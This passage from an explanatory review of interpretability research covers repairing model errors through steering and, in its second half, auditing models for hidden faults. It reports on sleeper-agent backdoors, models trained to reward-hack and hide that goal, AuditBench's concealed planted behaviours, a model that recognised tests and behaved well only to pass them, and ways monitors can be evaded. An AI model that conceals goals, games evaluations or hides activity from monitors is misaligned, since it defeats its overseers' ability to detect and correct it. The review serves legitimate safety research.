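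The gains in arithmetic were uneven. With 30 heads boosted, Pythia rose from 14.41 to 34.66 per cent on multiplication and from 19.91 to 34.75 per cent on division, but only from 0 to 2.5 per cent on subtraction. GPT-2 XL stayed at 0 per cent on addition and subtraction. Llama3-8b, which was already fairly good, gained 6 points on multiplication and 2 points or less on the other three operations.

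### How much reverse-engineering a repair needs

RASteer selects only components that contribute directly to the final scores. A circuit also includes the earlier components that pass information to them, so it should give a fuller diagnosis. Rai and colleagues therefore used activation patching to find circuits for the sub-tasks, ranked the attention heads by their effect, and boosted the top heads as RASteer does. This worked about as well as RASteer in models with more than a billion parameters, but it failed in smaller ones. On the four-parenthesis sub-task, GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large did not improve even when 60 heads were boosted.

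Amplifying a head can reduce accuracy on a task even when the head is necessary for that task. GPT-2 Medium reached about 100 per cent accuracy with RASteer's top ten heads boosted, but only 4 per cent when the researchers also boosted five circuit heads that act at earlier tokens.

The comparison somewhat favoured RASteer, though. Patching needs prompts that the model gets right, so the researchers could not look for a four-parenthesis circuit in any model that scored 0 per cent. They had to rank those models' heads using the easier sub-tasks, whereas RASteer could use labelled examples of the failure itself. The review's advice to study behaviours a model already performs well implies this limit. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 XL had the same handicap and its circuit ranking still worked.

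Full reverse-engineering was unnecessary for this failure and sometimes unhelpful. Rai and colleagues draw a similar lesson and argue for more work on components with a large direct effect on the output. They warn that their synthetic prompts may make RASteer look more effective than it is, and that the method assumes components' effects simply add up, so it could miss components that suppress noise. They compared RASteer only with the circuit ranking. RASteer needs 350 labelled examples per sub-task, so ordinary fine-tuning on those examples would have been an obvious baseline.

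### Missed hazards in medical messages

Two studies from 2026 had less success with repair. In March, *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four methods could correct a model that overlooks medical emergencies. A physician wrote half of its 400 short cases, and the other half came from real patient messages. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, flagged only 65 of the 144 cases that described a hazard. Yet a probe on the model's activations ranked a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98.2 per cent of the time.

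The first method used Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through a layer of named concepts that people can adjust. The other methods used Qwen. The table shows the best setting for each method.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Adjusting random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Clamping SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
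| Activation patching at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The last two methods are nearly the same, since both add the average difference between the activations on detected and missed hazards. Basu and colleagues computed this difference from the same cases they tried to correct, which should have helped, but the better method still left 60 of the 79 errors uncorrected. At a tenth of the strength, it corrected five and lost five, no better than a random direction. At half strength, the chosen direction did clearly better than a random one, but they ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at full strength.

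The SAE result is weak evidence about SAEs in general. Basu and colleagues trained theirs on only 62,662 activations from the 400 cases, and about 1,455 features were active on each token, a large number for a sparse autoencoder. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but a poor SAE could also explain the result.

A more serious problem is how they counted errors. A program searched each answer for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalent advice in the third person. With a better search, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45 to 73 per cent, so about half of the 79 hazards counted as missed may have been detected. Some of the corrections may therefore have changed only the wording. The table also leaves out harmless cases, so it doesn't show whether steering caused more false alarms.

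Basu and colleagues read too much into the probe when they describe the difference between its performance and the model's answers as a gap between knowledge and action. The probe already scored 96 per cent at the earliest layer, before the model had done much processing, so it may largely have detected words associated with hazards. The physician's cases were also far more likely to be hazardous than those from the other source (66 per cent against 6), so a probe could score well by picking up differences in style between the two. If the model never used this information to reach a decision, there is no reason to expect amplifying it to correct the answer.

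### Wrong signs in mathematics

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied an error with a much clearer location. In long calculations, models sometimes get one plus or minus sign wrong and do everything else correctly. Because of one wrong sign, for example, Qwen-2.5-72B gave 323 for a determinant whose value is 83. Agarwal and colleagues collected 3,253 right and wrong solutions to determinant and integration-by-parts problems from five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters.

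They replayed each solution up to the sign in question and used the logit lens to measure, at every layer, how much higher the written sign scored than the alternative. In 70 to 100 per cent of the errors with a clear lead, depending on the model and task, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the network. They then subtracted a "minus" direction at the layers that contributed most and counted how many wrongly written minus signs flipped.

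On cases set aside for testing, the chosen direction flipped the sign in 4 to 93 per cent of errors. The highest share was 13 of 14 errors by Llama-3.3-70B on integration by parts. Phi-4's errors were the most sharply located, with 97 per cent peaking late on one task and 100 per cent on the other, but only about 4 per cent flipped on either task. Agarwal and colleagues had predicted from an earlier batch of cases that Phi-4's errors would be hard to flip. A random direction of the same size flipped only one of 923 signs across the whole experiment, so the chosen direction had a real effect in the other models.

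They give several reasons for the difference. Phi-4 writes the sign redundantly across about 15 layers, and its typical lead is so large that removing part of it changes nothing. Qwen has a "rescue" layer that opposes the layers pushing towards minus. The researchers distinguish "stamp" layers, which always push towards minus, from "amplifier" layers, which reinforce whichever sign is already ahead, and they argue that stamps are easier to steer. Their results don't fit this explanation well, because Llama's key layer is a pure amplifier, yet Llama was among the easiest models to steer.

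Even when the method flipped a wrong sign, it was often a poor repair. On determinants, subtracting the direction flipped 35 per cent of Llama's wrong minus signs but also broke 95 per cent of its correct ones, because the direction represented minus signs rather than mistakes. The researchers also knew exactly where each wrong sign was, but someone using the model would not.

This helps to explain why RASteer worked so much better. Its best heads distinguished the right token from the wrong ones on several kinds of prompt, so amplifying them moved the model towards the right answer, whichever token that was. Agarwal and colleagues found no direction that separated wrong minus signs from right ones. Knowing where a model makes an error is much less useful for repairing it than finding a part of the model that gets the answer right.

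### The cost of a diagnosis

Diagnosis also takes a lot of work. Rai and colleagues avoided reconstructing whole mechanisms partly because of the labour involved, and the 2025 review calls for automated ways to generate hypotheses about what components do.

In June 2026, Yao's group and researchers at Ohio State University tested how far language model agents could take over the work of explaining circuits. For *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli et al., 2026), they built a benchmark of 84 small transformers with 163 components in total. Each transformer implements a known program, such as sorting or counting, so the researchers know what every component does. The design also prevents an agent from simply recalling a published explanation.

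Their agent, HyVE, receives a circuit that someone has already located and works through it one component at a time. It examines the component's activations, proposes what the component does, and writes and runs code that changes the component to test the proposal. If the test refutes the proposal, HyVE tries again, up to three times. Khan and colleagues ran it with four language models. All scores in the table are out of 1.

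| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right type of role, from five | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of role description | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Right account of the whole task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without error | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The scores for role type look better than they are, since always choosing the most common type would score 0.44. The three stronger models nearly always based their proposals on their observations but had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4, for example, designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed to run. The fixed procedure made the agents more rigorous. On a subset of 31 circuits, Claude Code, a general coding agent using the same Claude model, described the whole task correctly just as often but tested cause and effect in only 15.

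The benchmark's circuits average about two components, but Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Human judges rated eight of Claude's ten descriptions correct and two partly correct. They rated six of GPT-5.4's correct and three partly correct. Gemini had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, but seven of its ten were wrong here, often because they treated a suggestive logit-lens reading as proof that a component mattered. A researcher would still have to check such explanations before basing a repair on them.

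## Auditing models for safety, and the sceptics' case

A safety auditor, unlike someone repairing a known fault, may not know whether a model has a fault at all. A model with a hidden fault may behave well whenever people test it. Knowledge of the model's internals ought to be especially valuable in auditing, because behavioural tests cover only the situations the testers thought of.

### What an auditor could look for

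Rai and colleagues discuss three ways of using a model's internals for safety: listing its features, watching its activations for warning signs, and decoding whole statements that it represents.

Listing a model's features, or "enumerative safety", would be most valuable if the list were complete, because an auditor could then rule a danger out rather than merely fail to find one. No current method produces a complete list. Templeton's team suspected that their SAEs had captured only a fraction of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet and had missed many rare ones. The feature for a dangerous intention that the model seldom acts on could easily be among the rare ones.

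The labels would also have to be right. Yao co-wrote *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey published in November with 27 authors, which describes how a safety team could go wrong. The team inspects the 1,000 features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception, and concludes that the model is safe. But a feature the team never checked, because its label looked harmless, might contribute to deception. The model may also have features that the SAE missed. Barez and colleagues recommend that auditors state how much of the model they examined and claim nothing about the rest.

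Monitoring requires much less, and a probe on one layer may be enough. It is attractive because a model could plan to deceive someone without writing anything suspicious. Some evidence for this approach comes from "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt. Standard tests of behaviour missed the problem, but in 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues detected it from the models' activations.

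A monitor has to catch real cases without raising many false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches every harmful one but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It would raise about 100 false alarms for each real case. Barez and colleagues also warn that monitors can stop working on unfamiliar inputs without any visible error. A model might learn to hide the activity that a monitor looks for. Knowing the directions linked to refusal and jailbreaking could help attackers as well as defenders.

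Decoding statements would address a weakness in both of the other approaches. As Rai and colleagues point out, a feature for "kill" does not show whether the model represents "I support killing humans" or "I oppose killing humans". An auditor would need to know how the model combines its features into a proposition, and whether it treats that proposition as its own view or is just representing something in the text. In 2023, Feng and Steinhardt took a first step by giving a model sentences saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They identified "binding vectors" that the model uses to link Alice to Paris and Bob to Bangkok, but reading a model's intentions would require much more.

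A more direct method is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report that current oracles make things up and give vague answers. Oracles are also hard to evaluate, because an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, which adds little to reading the text. Bauer and colleagues changed the training in four ways and made the oracles easier to use, but only marginally more capable.

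Results can also depend heavily on which layer the oracle reads. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports a test built around 20 secret words, in which one oracle scored 6 per cent when it read the layer halfway through a model and 41 per cent when it read a layer three-quarters of the way through. The researchers could pick the better layer because they knew the right answers, but an auditor looking for an unknown intention could not. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes a more worrying failure, in which oracles trained on activations from models that were hiding a particular word learned not to report that word. An oracle may therefore report nothing even when a model is hiding something.

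### Searching for planted goals

Researchers can test auditing methods fairly only if they know what there is to find, so they plant a fault and ask other people to look for it. The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025. They gave a model the goal of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how it is scored instead of doing what people want. They also trained it to conceal this goal. Four teams who did not know the goal then investigated the model with different techniques, and three found the goal.

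The result shows that people can uncover a concealed goal, and Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind counts it as a success for SAEs. But one model and four teams are too few to measure how much any single tool contributed. Human auditors also cannot repeat the game once they know the answer. Anthropic researchers later gave the same model to an AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. The agent solved the game 13 per cent of the time under realistic conditions, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025).

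The most informative comparison so far comes from *AuditBench*, in which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours included flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation. For each behaviour they trained four versions, two on chats that displayed it and two on fictional documents that described it. In each pair, one version learned to conceal the behaviour by imitating evasive answers. The other also learned from examples of confessions to avoid, which made the concealment more effective.

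An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. It could chat with the model in every run, and it ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The table gives some of the overall results. "Black-box" tools use only the model's inputs and outputs, while "white-box" tools read or change its activations.

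| Tool added to ordinary chat | Type | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0 |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2 |
| Choosing the start of the model's answer, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6 |
| No added tool | – | 35.5 |
| The same three tools without a helper model | Black-box | 34.5 to 35.0 |
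| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3 |

White-box tools helped only on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker concealment training. On these models, the five tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 per cent to an average of 46.9 per cent. Without honesty steering, the average would have been about 51 per cent. But text completion with a helper reached 86.6 per cent on the same models. On the models with stronger concealment training, white-box tools lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

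In one of the successes, an SAE helped the agent audit an easy model that was sceptical about AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The SAE turned up features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about policy. However, the agent succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, and in 15 runs each with two of the black-box tools with helpers.

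In other cases the agent had good evidence and did not use it. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected answers to tests. The SAE found features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap".

This gap makes the comparison less damaging to interpretability than the table suggests. The leading black-box tools included a second model that wrote varied prompts, and without it they did no better than chat. The white-box tools had filters to remove noise but no such model to run experiments. A more capable investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might also get more out of an SAE. Even so, an auditor choosing among the tools as they stood would have picked the black-box ones.

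*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) raises another doubt by showing that the way researchers plant a behaviour can affect how well interpretability tools appear to work. Wang and colleagues examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as one for when to buy a car. The training had damaged the models' ability to hold a conversation and made their reasoning look unnatural. Wang and colleagues then retrained the models on the same rules with a gentler method. The logit lens improved most at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

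Tests on damaged models may therefore underestimate interpretability. But planting a behaviour can make it too easy to find, because narrow training leaves traces in the activations that simple techniques can detect. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a fault that arises in ordinary training might be more spread out and harder to detect.

### Evidence from inside a model before release

The clearest case of internal evidence changing a safety assessment is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, describes what happened. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. When interpretability researchers subtracted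 a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

The intervention mattered because the usual alternative is to make tests more realistic, which is hard when a model is good at spotting them. But it involved little understanding of the model's mechanisms. The researchers derived the best vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Google DeepMind's team describes the project as applying interpretability skills, not as mechanistic interpretability itself. It would probably count under the review's broad definition, but it is stronger evidence that working with activations is useful than that knowing mechanisms is.

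The 8 per cent figure also needs some caution. Google DeepMind's team notes that in this kind of work it is hard to tell whether steering reveals how a model would behave outside a test or produces new behaviour as a side effect. In AuditBench, models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have.

Anthropic has since tested its audit as a whole. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two harmless ones. The three models had not been trained to conceal their behaviour, so this was an easier test than AuditBench's. The test also doesn't separate what internal evidence contributed from what the auditors learned by talking to the models.

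### The sceptics' arguments

Stephen Casper argued in 2023 that interpretability researchers should show that their tools beat others on real tasks. The record is mixed by that standard. Prompting beat steering in AxBench, and black-box tools performed best in AuditBench. The evidence that favours interpretability tools includes the case of Sonnet 4.5 and a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues. In that study, an AI agent that compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

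Casper is not against looking inside models. Barez and colleagues base much of their account of the limits of black-box methods on a 2024 paper by Casper and others. Casper also co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), which sets out what the field must still do to reach most of its practical goals, including monitoring. The dispute is more about standards of evidence than about whether the research should continue.

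Nanda's team applied a similar standard to its own work. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how accurately they rebuilt activations with few features. The team later decided that this was a poor measure of whether SAEs were useful. It had also predicted that a probe built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar inputs than an ordinary probe, because people could understand what the SAE probe relied on. This prediction was mostly wrong, and in 2025 the team reported that SAE probes did worse than simple linear probes at detecting harmful intent. It then gave SAE research a lower priority.

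This is strong evidence against using SAEs where someone already knows what to detect and can collect examples of it. It doesn't count against monitoring activations, because the linear probe that outperformed them also reads activations. Nanda's team still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. That distinction is reasonable, and the AuditBench model that opposed AI regulation fits it, although other tools did better than SAEs in that case too.

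Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott objected more fundamentally in 2025 that complex systems are hard to explain from their smallest parts upwards. Research on very small networks gives this some support. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained how such networks learn a type of abstract algebra. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete. Large models add further obstacles. Some compensate when a researcher disables a component, which hides what the component did. Many modern models also send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, so patching one layer can change which sub-networks the later layers use.

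The objection is much weaker against methods that do not start from the smallest parts. A researcher can collect examples of a behaviour such as lying and look for a direction in the activations associated with it. Rai and colleagues include such work in the field, although they note that others reserve "mechanistic" for the bottom-up approach. Even if Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that complete explanations are out of reach, useful monitors may still be possible.

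Nanda has come to a similar view. Introducing a 2025 interview with him, Robert Wiblin wrote that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. If so, interpretability alone could not be trusted to detect deception, but Nanda still regards it as one useful layer of protection among several.

His team's "pragmatic" programme follows from this. Researchers should choose a problem that matters for the safety of future AI and find a task on today's models that measures progress on it. They should try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only when those fail. Google DeepMind recommends this approach even to researchers whose goal is to understand models. They can test their understanding by predicting, for example, which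 small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving people.

Some researchers object that this will discourage important science, because nobody can predict the use of a major discovery before making it. The programme leaves room for curiosity, but Nanda's team aims to limit open exploration to about two weeks before looking for a task to validate the results. Neither side can know in advance whether that is long enough, because it depends on how deep the undiscovered principles are.

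Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his 2025 essay "The Urgency of Interpretability" that people need to understand AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful. He set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Leo Gao, whom Barez and colleagues cite as a proponent of "ambitious" interpretability, argues that partial understanding cannot rule out hidden failures or deception in future systems. Gao accepts that current tools fall far short and suggests starting with loose measures of success and tightening them as methods improve.

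Gao is right that neither a probe nor a black-box test can prove that a model has no hidden goal. Complete understanding would therefore be valuable, but that doesn't show that anyone can achieve it. Nanda's team argues that an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere, without claiming that complete understanding is impossible. The evidence from audits so far favours Nanda, since the methods that have helped did not depend on anything close to a complete explanation.

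### Where Yao and co-authors stand

Yao and co-authors agree with the sceptics that the field has relied on toy tasks and lacked baselines. The two sides differ mainly about what to do next. In their review, Yao and co-authors call for better interpretability techniques, especially ones that need less computing power and human labour, and for combinations of existing ones. Nanda's team would begin with the safety problem and use no interpretability if a better prompt solved it. A new doctoral student could reasonably follow either approach, but only Nanda's would regularly show when interpretability was unnecessary.

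Yao moves closer to that position in the 2026 survey. Barez and colleagues ask whether safety tasks "can be achieved just as well without interpretability methods or insights". They describe many researchers' assumption that understanding a model makes it safer as "largely untested". They also report that activation oracles have not given auditing agents clear gains. They conclude, much as Nanda does, that interpretability should be one of several safeguards, alongside tests of behaviour.

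They remain more optimistic in one respect, expecting mechanistic analysis to be "indispensable" in the near term because it can diagnose failures that tests of behaviour miss. The sleeper agents are an example, but researchers had planted that fault, and AuditBench is evidence against the claim. The survey's advice for auditing is more cautious. Barez and colleagues list SAEs and circuit discovery alongside probes as promising methods for monitoring a model in use, but for auditing a model before release they list tests of behaviour, probes and automated auditing by language models.
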